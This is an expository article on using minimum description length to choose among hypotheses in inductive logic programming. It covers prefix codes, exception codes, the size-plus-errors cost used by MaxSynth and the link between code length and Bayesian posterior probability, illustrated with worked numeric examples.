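# Minimum description length as a cost function for choosing hypotheses

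## Code lengths, probabilities and logical hypotheses

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. It treats each hypothesis as a way to compress the data and selects the one that lets a sender transmit both the hypothesis and the data in the fewest bits. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. Statisticians use it, for instance, to decide what degree of polynomial to fit to a set of measurements. Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning whose hypotheses are sets of if-then rules, use it to decide whether a rule saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. Applying the principle to ILP is awkward because it rests on a correspondence between code lengths and probabilities, and ordinary if-then rules contain no probabilities.

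Learning and compression are linked because any regularity in data, strict or statistical, allows a shorter description. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length.

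### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A code assigns a string of bits, the codeword, to each message that a sender might want to transmit. Suppose there are four possible messages, and sender and receiver agree on this table:

| Message | Codeword | Length in bits | 2^−length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| c | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| d | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

This is a prefix code because no codeword is the beginning of another, so the sender can run codewords together without commas. A receiver who gets 010110 reads 0, which can only be a, then 10, which is b, then 110, which is c. If b had the codeword 01 instead, a receiver who saw a 0 could not tell whether a had arrived or b had begun. Using only prefix codes does not require longer codewords, because, as Grünwald notes, for any code whose strung-together messages are always decodable there is a prefix code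 with the same lengths.

The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords in a prefix code can be. It states that the sum of 2^−length over all messages is at most 1. Each term is the fraction of infinite strings of 0s and 1s that begin with that message's codeword. In the table, half of all such strings begin with 0, the codeword for a, a quarter begin with 10, and an eighth each begin with 110 and 111. In a prefix code no string can begin with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can construct a prefix code with those lengths. The sum for the table is exactly 1, so shortening one codeword requires lengthening another.

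Short descriptions are just as scarce when the messages are hypotheses. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) bases its account of simplicity on the fact that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. For example, at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a description of ten bits or fewer, however many hypotheses there are and whatever code is used.

The MDL principle depends on the fact that positive numbers adding up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities. Treating 2^−length as the probability of a message turns the table into a probability distribution in which a has probability 1/2, b has 1/4, and c and d have 1/8 each. (If a code's sum is less than 1, the remainder goes to an imaginary message that nobody sends.) Conversely, any distribution gives a code in which a message of probability p has a codeword of −log2 p bits, rounded up to a whole number.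 A message of probability 1/8, or 2^−3, gets three bits. Rounding adds less than one bit to a message, however long the message is, so MDL theorists ignore it and work with lengths such as 3.32 bits. They need only the lengths, not the codewords.

How good a code is depends on how often each message occurs. If a, b, c and d occur with the probabilities in the table, the table's code averages 1.75 bits per message, compared with 2 bits for a code that uses two bits for every message. If all four are equally common, the table's code averages 2.25 bits, so the two-bit code is better. In general, no code has a shorter expected length than one that uses −log2 p bits for each message of probability p.

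Sender and receiver must also agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise, they could assign the codeword 1 to the observed string and call it perfectly compressed. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has a probability below 2^−k of compressing a string of fair coin tosses by more than k bits. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

### The uniform code

Often there is no reason to expect any one of N messages more than another, so each gets probability 1/N and takes log2 N bits to encode. Naming one of four items takes 2 bits, and naming one of the ten digits takes log2 10, or about 3.32 bits.

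The same reasoning gives the code length for a selection of several items. There are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to pick k items out of n when their order does not matter, so specifying the selection takes log2 C(n,k) bits. For three numbers out of ten, C(10,3) is 120 and the code length is 6.91 bits. Naming the three one after another at 3.32 bits each would take 9.97 bits, because that code also allows repeats and records the order. The code length drops quickly as the pool shrinks. Three items out of four take log2 4, or 2 bits, and three out of three take 0 bits.

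These figures assume that the receiver already knows n and k. If k is unknown, the sender has to transmit it first. For ten items, this takes log2 11, or 3.46 bits, if all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely. Whole numbers with no upper limit have no uniform code, since infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Grünwald gives a simple substitute that uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for the number k, so the number 1 takes one bit and the number 8 takes seven.

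### Hypotheses with and without probabilities

A probabilistic hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible data set. For the string with four times as many 0s as 1s, one such hypothesis is that each bit is independently 0 with probability 0.8. The matching code uses −log2 0.8, or 0.32, bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1. A string with 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s therefore takes about 7,219 bits, compared with 10,000 under the fair-coin hypothesis. Even an unlikely string has a finite code length under this hypothesis, such as about 23,219 bits for ten thousand 1s in a row.

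Some hypotheses assign probabilities to data only after we add an assumption. For a polynomial, we can assume that measured values scatter around the curve with normally distributed noise. Once a hypothesis H assigns probabilities, Grünwald considers −log2 P(D|H) the only reasonable choice for the length of the data D encoded with the help of H, where P(D|H) is the probability of the data given the hypothesis. MDL adds the length of the hypothesis itself and minimises the sum.

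A logical hypothesis, together with background knowledge, entails some statements and not others. The entailed statements must be true whenever the hypothesis and the background knowledge are true. The hypothesis does not assign probabilities, so it does not rank the statements within either group by how likely they are.

### Logic programs and the number example

The running example is a small learning task from *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025). The learner has to work out an unknown property f of the numbers 0 to 9. Its background knowledge, which it takes for granted, consists of fourteen facts, written in the form prime(2): 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime; 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even; and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are odd.

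The learner has three labelled examples. It should treat the positive examples, f(2) and f(5), as true and the negative example, f(3), as false. The other seven numbers are unlabelled. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes the general task as searching for a hypothesis that, with the background knowledge, entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

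One candidate is the rule

f(X) if prime(X)

in which X stands for any number. The part before "if" is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. A body may hold several conditions, all of which must be met. Each atomic statement in a rule, or the negation of one, is a literal, so this rule has two literals. A logic program is a finite set of such rules and facts. To find what this one entails, substitute numbers for X: prime(2) is among the facts, so f(2) follows, and f(3), f(5) and f(7) follow in the same way. These four statements are the rule's extension, the set of possible examples that it entails.

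The program leaves f(4) open. The background omits prime(4) but does not state that 4 is not prime, and even if 4 is not prime, it might have the property f for some other reason. A program built only from facts and rules of this plain kind can never entail that anything is false. ILP therefore usually adopts the closed-world assumption, which counts whatever the program does not entail as false. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) justify this formally in *Inductive Logic Programming*. A program without negation has a unique smallest model, the smallest set of statements that makes all its facts and rules true, and every statement is either true or false in that model. Under this assumption, the prime rule classifies all ten numbers, four as having f and six as lacking it.

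Under the closed-world assumption, new knowledge can cancel old conclusions when a rule body contains "not", which makes the logic non-monotonic. For example, if the background omitted prime(7), the rule "f(X) if odd(X), not prime(X)" would entail f(7), and adding the missing fact would remove that conclusion. The assumption can also add examples that nobody observed. Muggleton and De Raedt report that in most applications of their time, people supplied only positive examples and derived the negative ones by treating everything else as false. In the number task, this would make all eight numbers other than 2 and 5 negative examples, although the observer had checked only one of the eight.

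With every statement now true or false under a hypothesis, each labelled example falls under one of four headings. A true positive (tp) is a positive example that the hypothesis entails, and a false negative (fn) is a positive example that it does not entail. A false positive (fp) is a negative example that it entails, and a true negative (tn) is a negative example that it does not. The counts for four hypotheses are:

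| Hypothesis | Numbers in its extension | tp | fn | fp | tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(X) if prime(X) | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f(X) if even(X) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(X) if odd(X) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the two facts f(2) and f(5) | 2, 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it entails every positive example and consistent if it entails no negative one. The prime rule is complete but not consistent, and the even rule is consistent but not complete. Only the pair of facts is both, because it repeats the positive examples. Training data often contain mistakes, so most ILP systems look for a compromise between the two properties rather than requiring both. By default, the well-known system Aleph scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. The prime rule and the even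 rule then score 1 each, the odd rule 0, and the pair of facts 2. If a score counts only errors, no hypothesis can score better than a list of the positive examples, however many there are, unless the data contradict themselves. Penalizing length as well can let a general rule score better than the list.

The length of the rules is straightforward to measure, since one can count their literals or encode them in bits, but it is harder to assign a code length to the data. The prime rule entails f(3), which is a negative example, but the rule does not specify how improbable that mismatch is or, therefore, how many bits should encode it. It also gives no probability that the sample would consist of 2, 3 and 5.

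### Origins

Researchers measured hypotheses by message length before they applied the idea to logic. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, produce them. Wallace and Boulton (1968), working on taxonomy, proposed in *An information measure for classification* that the best way to sort specimens into classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements, including the description of the classes. They wrote a program, SNOB, that applied this measure. Their work grew into the minimum message length (MML) principle, which Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, extended to hypotheses of any kind, adding that a message counts as an explanation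 only if it is shorter than the data. Rissanen's 1978 paper started the separate MDL tradition. By Grünwald's account, Rissanen knew of Wallace's work but was inspired mainly by Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of complexity and Hirotugu Akaike's method of model selection. Compression reached logic learning around 1990, as ILP was taking shape. J. Ross Quinlan published the rule learner FOIL in 1990, and Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991. In 1994, a survey by Muggleton and De Raedt treated the compression techniques already in use within a single Bayesian framework, and Conklin and Witten used MML to learn logic programs. The MDL label has stayed in use since. *HyDI* (2026), a system for classifying chemical compounds, relies on the ILP program Popper, whose MDL cost is the size of the hypothesis plus the number of examples it gets wrong.

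## The two-part code and the price of exceptions

A two-part code transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D encoded with its help. The length of the whole message is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the hypothesis cost and L(D|H) is the data cost, both in bits. MDL selects the hypothesis that makes this sum smallest. Adding detail to a hypothesis usually raises the hypothesis cost and lowers the data cost, so a detail belongs in the hypothesis only if it saves more bits in the data than it takes to state.

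Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, worked out such a code for decision trees, which classify an object by testing one attribute after another until they reach a leaf labelled with a class. In their setup, sender and receiver have the same table of objects and attributes, but the receiver's copy lacks the column giving each object's class, so the sender transmits only that column. The same arrangement works for logic programs. Both parties share the background knowledge and know which examples are in the sample, and the message identifies the positive ones. In the number task, the receiver knows that the sample consists of 2, 3 and 5 and lacks only the three labels. Sending the labels one by one takes one bit per example, so a useful hypothesis has to make the message shorter than that.

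### An exceptions code

Once the receiver has a hypothesis that classifies every example, the sender only needs to point out the examples that it gets wrong. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, the sender states the number of exceptions, k, and then which k of the n examples they are. With uniform codes for both steps, the data cost is

log2(n + 1) + log2 C(n,k)

With only two classes, the receiver recovers the true labels by reversing the label of each exception.

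A different procedure, which Quinlan and Rivest credit to Rissanen, takes exactly as many bits. The sender goes through the examples in order and reports whether the hypothesis is right or wrong on each. After s errors in t examples, the code assigns probability (s + 1)/(t + 2) to an error on the next example, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If only the third of four examples is an error, the four reports have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 1/20, so the code length is log2 20, or 4.32 bits. The formula above also gives this length, as log2 5 + log2 4. The exceptions code therefore amounts to estimating the hypothesis's error rate from the data, without needing that rate in advance.

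Suppose a sample has 100 examples, half of them positive. Hypothesis A takes 20 bits to encode and makes 10 errors, while hypothesis B takes 60 bits and makes 2. The empty hypothesis has no rules and takes 0 bits, but it entails none of the 50 positive examples, so all of them are exceptions. The table gives the total code lengths for this sample and for one ten times as large with the same error rates.

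| Examples | Hypothesis | Errors | Hypothesis cost | Data cost | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | empty | 50 | 0 | 103.0 | 103.0 |
| 100 | A | 10 | 20 | 50.6 | 70.6 |
| 100 | B | 2 | 60 | 18.9 | 78.9 |
| 1,000 | empty | 500 | 0 | 1,004.7 | 1,004.7 |
| 1,000 | A | 100 | 20 | 474.4 | 494.4 |
| 1,000 | B | 20 | 60 | 147.9 | 207.9 |

B takes 40 more bits to state than A. With 100 examples, B saves only 31.7 bits on exceptions, so A gives the shorter message. With 1,000 examples, B saves 326.5 bits. The extra 40 bits are fixed, while the saving grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, so B's message becomes the shorter one at about 125 examples.

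### Listing the data in either part

With the empty hypothesis, the second part of the message has to list all 50 positive examples. The sender could instead make that list the hypothesis. Using the same code, the list takes 103.0 bits and reporting that there are no exceptions takes another 6.7, for a total of 109.7. Moving the list from one part of the message to the other therefore saves nothing. The list is also useless for prediction. Wahlig (2021) points out in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* that a program that merely stores the positive examples returns false for every input outside the training set.

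Both messages are longer than the plain list of labels, which takes 100 bits, so Wallace and Georgeff would not accept either as an explanation. But the message based on A is 29.4 bits shorter than the plain list. If coin tosses had produced the labels, the chance that any hypothesis would save more than 29 bits would be less than one in 500 million, by Grünwald's bound. This bound already accounts for a search through many hypotheses, because they all share one code, which has few short messages.

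A small sample may not justify any hypothesis. Quinlan and Rivest illustrate this with a table of the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind on 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for an unspecified activity. In their code for trees, each leaf takes one bit to mark it as a leaf and one to name its default class, and each test takes one bit plus the bits that name the attribute. The code then lists the exceptions leaf by leaf. Since the default class is the more common one in its leaf, at most half the examples there can be exceptions, so stating their number takes slightly fewer bits.

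| Tree | Tree cost | Exceptions | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one leaf, "suitable" | 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| one test, on humidity | 7.0 | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| three tests, five leaves, no errors | 18.2 | 5.6 | 23.8 |

The tree without errors still needs 5.6 bits for exceptions, because the sender has to report that each of the five leaves has none. The single leaf gives the shortest message of the three, so the best guess for a new Saturday is "suitable" whatever the weather. Even that message is longer than the plain column, which takes 14 bits. Quinlan and Rivest also consider testing the row number, which would give every morning its own leaf and remove all errors. This tree is a list of the data in another form, and its 14 leaves alone take 28 bits.

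### Corrections to the code

The choice of hypothesis depends on how efficient both codes are. A wasteful code for trees exaggerates the description length of large trees and so favors trees that are too small, while a wasteful code for exceptions favors trees that are too large. Quinlan and Rivest noticed that their tree code wastes bits when attributes have many values and proposed a remedy. Wallace and Patrick (1993), in *Coding Decision Trees*, found an error in the derivation of the message lengths that did not affect which tree came out best. They also proposed a more efficient description of trees with more than two branches at a test and a better code for the leaves.

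Quinlan and Rivest suspected that some inefficiency remained, because the selected trees seemed too small on two of their six data sets. They tried multiplying the code length of the data by a constant c, which is roughly equivalent to supplying every example c times. With c = 2, the error rate on new examples fell from 17.9% to 11.5% on one of these data sets and from 20.5% to 13.5% on the other. They had little theory to justify any value except 1 and left the question open.

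The way an exceptions code treats different kinds of error can also distort the choice of hypothesis. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (Quinlan 1994) reported that a common way of applying MDL to theories that assign classes without probabilities can select poor predictors. The problem arises with theories that predict a class much more or less often than it occurs. Suppose that the sender lists false positives among the examples that a rule covers and false negatives among the rest. If a rule covers 60 of 100 examples, with ten false positives and no false negatives, locating its errors takes log2 C(60,10), or 36.1 bits. If a rule covers 50, with five errors of each kind, locating them takes 2 log2 C(50,5), or 42.0 bits. Both rules make ten errors, but the one that predicts the class too often needs about six fewer bits. Quinlan improved the results by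 adding a simple bias to the selection. *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan 1995) replaced this ad hoc penalty with a new encoding that had similar benefits, and reported a small gain in accuracy.

Quinlan's rule learner FOIL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, in *Induction of Logic Programs*, explain that encoding a rule may not take more bits than identifying the examples it covers. In one of their tasks, FOIL learns what it means for an element to belong to a list. There are 21 pairs of an element and a list, ten of them positive, and the first rule FOIL finds covers six. Selecting six pairs out of 21 takes log2 C(21,6), or 15.7 bits, so a rule that covers six pairs may not take more than 15.7 bits to encode. This rules out elaborate rules that cover few examples. However, it does not minimise the two-part sum, because FOIL applies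 the limit to one rule at a time and exempts certain conditions that serve mainly to introduce new variables.

### An argument for adding the two costs

The lengths of the two parts are added because the sender transmits one after the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, arrive at the same kind of sum without assuming codes or probabilities. They assume a person can rank theories by plausibility given any database, meaning a finite collection of observations in which only the number of each type matters. They ask what form the ranking must take if it meets certain consistency conditions.

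The order axiom requires that the person can compare any two theories given any database, and that the comparisons are transitive. The Archimedean axiom requires that if adding a set of observations has ever reversed a ranking in favour of one theory, adding enough copies of that set to any database makes that theory the more plausible one. The recombination axiom is less obvious. Suppose we divide a collection of observations into two databases in two different ways. If one theory is more plausible given each database of the first division, the axiom rules out its rival being more plausible given each database of the second.

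Gilboa and Schmeidler add two technical conditions, which ensure that further observations could put any four theories in any order and could make any three equally plausible. They prove that there is then a number w(H) for each theory and a number v(H,x) for each theory and type of observation x, such that the person ranks theories by

w(H) + Σ I(x) v(H,x)

where I(x) is the number of observations of type x and the sum runs over all types. If we read v(H,x) as the logarithm of the probability that H assigns to x, the second term is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the data given the theory. The first term is a fixed bonus for simplicity. Reversing the signs turns the bonus into a hypothesis cost and the log-likelihood into a data cost.

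The number w(H) need not be a description length, since the theorem allows it to express any fixed preference for a theory. Without a further axiom, v(H,x) need not match the probabilities that a statistical theory assigns. This generality makes the theorem relevant to logic programs, which assign no probabilities. Anyone whose rankings of logic programs satisfy the axioms ranks them as if each program had a likelihood.

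The recombination axiom takes a roundabout form because a simpler one would rule out reasonable reversals. The simpler axiom would require a theory that is better on each of two samples to be better on both together. Hypothesis A gives the shorter message for each of ten samples of 100 examples, but B gives the shorter message for all 1,000. This reversal is reasonable because the evidence for B accumulates while its complexity counts only once. Recombination avoids the problem by comparing two divisions of the same observations into the same number of parts. In either division, a theory's scores for the two parts add up to 2w(H) plus its fit to the whole collection, so an additive score always satisfies the axiom.

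Gilboa and Schmeidler test the axiom on a medical case. A common disease produces one of two symptoms but very rarely both, and a rare disease tends to produce both. Two observations of the first symptom suggest the common disease, as do two observations of the second. If we regroup these four observations so that each pair contains both symptoms, each pair suggests the rare disease. A doctor who ranks the diseases this way violates the axiom but reasons correctly. The axiom excludes learning from the combination of observations, so it suits cases in which the observations are independent.

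Simpson's paradox seems to be another counterexample. At the University of California, Berkeley, men had a higher rate of admission to graduate school overall, but women had a higher rate in almost every department. Dividing the applicants by department supports the opposite conclusion from dividing them at random. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that a single applicant, admitted or rejected, is not evidence for either theory, since both theories are about percentages. They restrict their model to cases in which every observation bears on every theory. Labelled examples meet this condition for logic programs, because a program classifies each example either correctly or incorrectly.

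The exceptions code still violates recombination. For example, suppose hypothesis A takes 20 bits and gets 18 of 200 examples wrong, while a rival takes 60 bits and gets none wrong. The examples can be divided into a sample of 24 with 12 of A's errors and a sample of 176 with the other 6, or into two samples of 100 with 9 errors each.

| Sample | Errors of A | Total for A | Total for the errorless rival |
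|---|---|---|---|
| 24 examples | 12 | 46.0 | 64.6 |
| 176 examples | 6 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
| 100 examples (each of two) | 9 | 67.4 | 66.7 |

A gives the shorter message for both samples of the uneven division, and the rival gives the shorter message for both samples of the even one. This happens because the number of bits needed to locate each error depends on how common errors are. Locating 12 errors among 24 examples takes 1.8 bits per error, while locating 9 among 100 takes 4.5. The violation is not a good reason to abandon the code, because someone who does not know the error rate ought to estimate it from the whole sample, just as the doctor ought to consider both symptoms together. It does mean that the axioms cannot justify this code length for the data, though they can justify one in which every error adds the same fixed number of bits.

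### The size-plus-errors cost

A fixed price is what current ILP systems use. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, define the cost of a hypothesis h as

size(h) + fp(h) + fn(h)

where size(h) is the number of literals, fp(h) the number of false positives and fn(h) the number of false negatives. A literal and an exception each cost one unit. The authors acknowledge that there is debate about what the data cost should be in a logical setting, and they choose to count the exceptions.

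To compare this with the exceptions code, suppose that a literal takes five bits, so that A has 4 literals and B has 12. With 100 examples, the totals are 4 + 10 for A and 12 + 2 for B, a tie at 14. Under the exceptions code, A is shorter by about eight bits, mainly because B's errors are rarer and each takes more bits to locate. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 104 for A and 32 for B, so B is better under both methods.

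The size-plus-errors cost does not include the number of examples. Ten errors add ten units whether the sample has 100 examples or 10,000, although the exceptions code needs 50.6 bits in the first case and 124.4 in the second. Giving each error a fixed weight amounts to assuming a particular rate of label noise. It also sets by convention how many bits of hypothesis one error should equal, which Quinlan and Rivest left open when they experimented with the multiplier c.

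The empty hypothesis costs as many units as there are positive examples. A hypothesis improves on it only if

tp(h) − fp(h) > size(h)

In other words, the positive examples it covers must outnumber its false positives by more than its number of literals. No rule in the number task comes close:

| Hypothesis | size | fp | fn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the two facts f(2) and f(5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
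| f(X) if prime(X) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| f(X) if even(X) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| f(X) if odd(X) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The empty hypothesis and the list of positive examples have the same cost for any sample without repeated examples, because each fact adds one literal to the program and removes one false negative. For the same reason, where the language allows facts about individual examples, memorising the positive examples that a program misses, by adding a fact for each, gives the same cost as leaving them as exceptions.

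An earlier version of the cost appears in Wahlig, whose score is the number of correctly classified examples minus the number of literals. Every example is either classified correctly or counted as an error, so maximising this score is the same as minimising size plus errors. In Wahlig's example, three trains are labelled eastbound, one of them by mistake, and one is labelled westbound. A three-literal rule gets only the mislabelled train wrong and has a cost of 4, while a seven-literal program fits all four labels and has a cost of 7. The comparison illustrates Wahlig's point that the score discourages overfitting. But the empty program has a cost of only 3, so by this score four trains are too few to justify either program.

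### Limits on the length of a rule

Under this cost, the best program never contains a rule with more literals than the positive examples it covers, provided that the program is not recursive. For example, if a rule has 6 literals and covers 4 positive examples, deleting it shortens the program by 6 literals and adds at most 4 false negatives and no false positives, so the cost falls by at least 2. This makes rare patterns hard to learn, because even a perfectly accurate six-literal rule can lower the cost only if it accounts for at least seven positive examples.

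Recursive programs, in which a rule refers to the property it defines, are an exception because their rules depend on one another. Wahlig's example is a program that recognises lists containing only even numbers. One rule accepts the empty list, and by itself covers at most one example. The other accepts a list if its first element is even and the rest of the list is acceptable. Without the first rule, the recursion would have no base case and the program would accept nothing. Hocquette and colleagues state their version of the limit for any part of a program, but their proof assumes that a combination of parts covers only what the parts cover separately, which is not true of recursive programs. The limit always holds for a complete program, since a program longer than the number of positive examples it covers has a higher cost than the empty hypothesis.

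Their system, MaxSynth, uses limits of this kind to discard many programs without testing them. When it has tested a program h, it considers the program's specialisations and generalisations. A specialisation, for instance one obtained by adding a condition to a rule, entails nothing that h does not entail. A generalisation entails everything that h entails. Suppose that A's ten errors in 100 examples are five false positives and five false negatives, so that it covers 45 of the 50 positive examples with its 4 literals. The limits are then:

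| Programs that cannot be best | Reason | Limit for A |
|---|---|---|
| specialisations with more than size + fp literals | they can remove at most the existing false positives | 9 |
| specialisations with more than tp literals | they cover no more positive examples than h | 45 |
| generalisations with more than size + fn literals | they can remove at most the existing false negatives | 9 |
| generalisations with more than (positives − fp) literals | they keep the false positives of h and cost more than the empty hypothesis | 45 |

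After testing A, the system can skip every specialisation and generalisation of A with ten or more literals. The limit based on tp is more useful for a program that covers few positive examples. If a four-literal rule covers only three positive examples, the system can skip every specialisation with four or more literals. On one task about the rules of a simple game, such limits reduced the number of programs that MaxSynth considered from 21,025 to 136 and the learning time from 109 seconds to 2.

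### Finding the exact minimum

Quinlan and Rivest found their trees by a greedy search, which grows a large tree one test at a time and then prunes it as long as pruning shortens the message. The result may not be the shortest possible message. MaxSynth finds the minimum of the size-plus-errors cost if it has time to finish. It generates small programs in order of size, tests them on the examples and keeps each one that covers at least one positive example, even if it also covers negative ones. It then uses a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver to choose which of these programs to combine.

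A MaxSAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and two kinds of conditions on them. The solver must satisfy every hard condition. It may violate a soft condition, but each has a weight, and the solver looks for the assignment with the smallest total weight of violations. MaxSynth uses one variable for each candidate program, which is true if the program is part of the combination, and one for each example, which is true if the combination covers the example. The conditions are:

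| Condition | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate h is not in the combination | soft | size(h) |
| A positive example is covered | soft | 1 |
| A negative example is not covered | soft | 1 |
| If a positive example is covered, some chosen candidate entails it | hard | – |
| If a negative example is not covered, no chosen candidate entails it | hard | – |

The cost to minimise is the total weight of the violated soft conditions, which equals the size of the chosen candidates plus the number of false negatives and false positives. The hard conditions make the example variables reflect which examples the chosen candidates cover. Without them, the solver could avoid all penalties by choosing no candidates and marking every positive example as covered and every negative one as not covered.

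In a small example, the numbers 0, 4 and 6 join the positive examples of the number task, so f holds for 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 but not for 3. The candidates are the prime, even and odd rules. Choosing no rule violates five soft conditions of weight 1, for a cost of 5. Choosing the even rule has a cost of 3, with 2 for its literals and 1 for missing the number 5. Adding the prime rule would cover 5, but its two literals and its coverage of the negative example 3 would raise the total cost to 5. None of the other five combinations has a cost below 5, so the solver returns the even rule alone and treats 5 as an exception.

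The encoding works only when a combination of programs covers exactly the examples that its members cover individually, so MaxSynth excludes recursive programs from it. Hocquette and colleagues give an example with lists of numbers. One program accepts lists that begin with 1. Another accepts lists that begin with 0 and, recursively, any list that is acceptable once its first element is removed. Neither program alone accepts [3, 1], but together they do, because removing the 3 leaves [1], which begins with 1. MaxSynth can still learn recursive programs, but it has to generate and test each one whole. The search ends when the next program size to try is at least the lowest cost found so far, because a program's cost is never less than its size.

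The program that exactly minimizes the cost may not be the correct one, even when the labels contain no mistakes. On the noiseless version of the same game task, the correct program has eleven literals, so its cost is 11. MaxSynth returned a five-literal program that misses two positive examples, for a cost of 7.

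## When the shortest description is the most probable hypothesis

Minimising a cost and finding the hypothesis most likely to be true are different aims. Bayes' theorem shows when they lead to the same choice. It states that

P(H|D) = P(H) P(D|H) / P(D)

where P(H) is the prior of a hypothesis H, P(D|H) is the likelihood, P(H|D) is the posterior, and P(D) is the average probability of the data over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Taking −log2 of both sides turns the products into sums:

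−log2 P(H|D) = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D|H) + log2 P(D)

Suppose the sender uses ideal codes for these probabilities, so that L(H) = −log2 P(H) and L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H). The length of the two-part message is then

L(H) + L(D|H) = −log2 P(H|D) − log2 P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the shortest message has the highest posterior.

Message lengths also give the odds between two hypotheses. If one hypothesis has a message d bits shorter, it is 2^d times as probable. For the sample of 100 examples, the total was 70.6 bits for hypothesis A and 78.9 bits for hypothesis B, so A is about 314 times as probable. B takes 40 more bits to state, so the prior favours A by a factor of 2^40, but the likelihood favours B by a factor of about 2^31.7. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) treats a difference of about 3.3 bits,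 or odds of ten to one, as a substantial preference.

### What the derivation assumes

The hypothesis code must define a prior, and by the Kraft inequality any prefix code does. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy conclude in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* that anyone who chooses a code for theories implicitly asserts a prior over them.

As with any prior, one has to fix this code before seeing the data. Grünwald shows that the code must not depend even on the number of observations, n. Otherwise, one could reserve the codewords for hypotheses that each memorise one possible sequence of n observations. MDL would then select the one that reproduces the data, and it would overfit no matter how large n became.

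The data code must define a likelihood for each hypothesis, so 2^−L(D|H), summed over all possible data sets, must equal 1, or at least have the same total for every hypothesis. If the total were 1 for one hypothesis and 8 for another, the second would get an undeserved three-bit advantage.

The exceptions code passes this test. There are C(n,k) ways to label n examples so that a hypothesis gets k of them wrong, and the code gives each a probability of 1/((n + 1) C(n,k)). Each of the n + 1 possible values of k therefore has a total probability of 1/(n + 1), and these add up to 1 whatever the hypothesis. Treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand gives the same probabilities. Makalic and Schmidt do the same calculation for successes in n trials and find that every number of successes from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

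P(D) drops out of the comparison only if every hypothesis encodes the same data. We therefore can't tell whether A or B is more probable by comparing A's 70.6 bits for 100 examples with B's 207.9 bits for 1,000. Grünwald notes that in classification one can leave out the bits needed to encode the inputs, because every hypothesis would use the same code for them. In the number task, leaving them out could change the ranking if some hypotheses made the sample of 2, 3 and 5 more probable than others did.

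The last assumption is that the hypotheses are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A code can cover only countably many hypotheses, because codewords are finite strings. Logic programs are countable because they are also finite strings, but the possible values of an unknown probability θ are not countable. A prior over these values is a density, which gives probabilities to intervals but a probability of zero to each single value, so no value is the most probable.

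The peak of the posterior density is a poor substitute because, as Dowe and colleagues point out, its position depends on how one expresses the parameter. Suppose that ten trials produce three successes and that all values of θ were equally likely beforehand. The posterior density of θ then peaks at 0.3. Someone who expresses the same beliefs in terms of θ², the probability of two successes in a row, finds the peak where θ is 2/9, or about 0.22.

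### A theorem that holds by definition

Muggleton and De Raedt state the equivalence for logic programs. They define the information content of a theory T as I(T) = −log2 p(T) and write Bayes' theorem as

I(T|E) = I(T) + I(E|T) − I(E)

where E is the evidence. Their Theorem 6.1 states that the theory with the smallest I(T|E) is the one with the largest posterior p(T|E). The proof takes one line: I(T|E) is −log2 p(T|E) by definition, and a logarithm rises whenever its argument does.

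The theorem therefore holds for any probabilities, but it does not apply to a cost in literals and errors until someone shows that these are logarithms of probabilities. Muggleton and De Raedt assume this when they identify MDL with minimising I(T|E). In practice, an ILP system starts from a particular measure of programs and errors, and one has to check whether any prior and likelihood match it.

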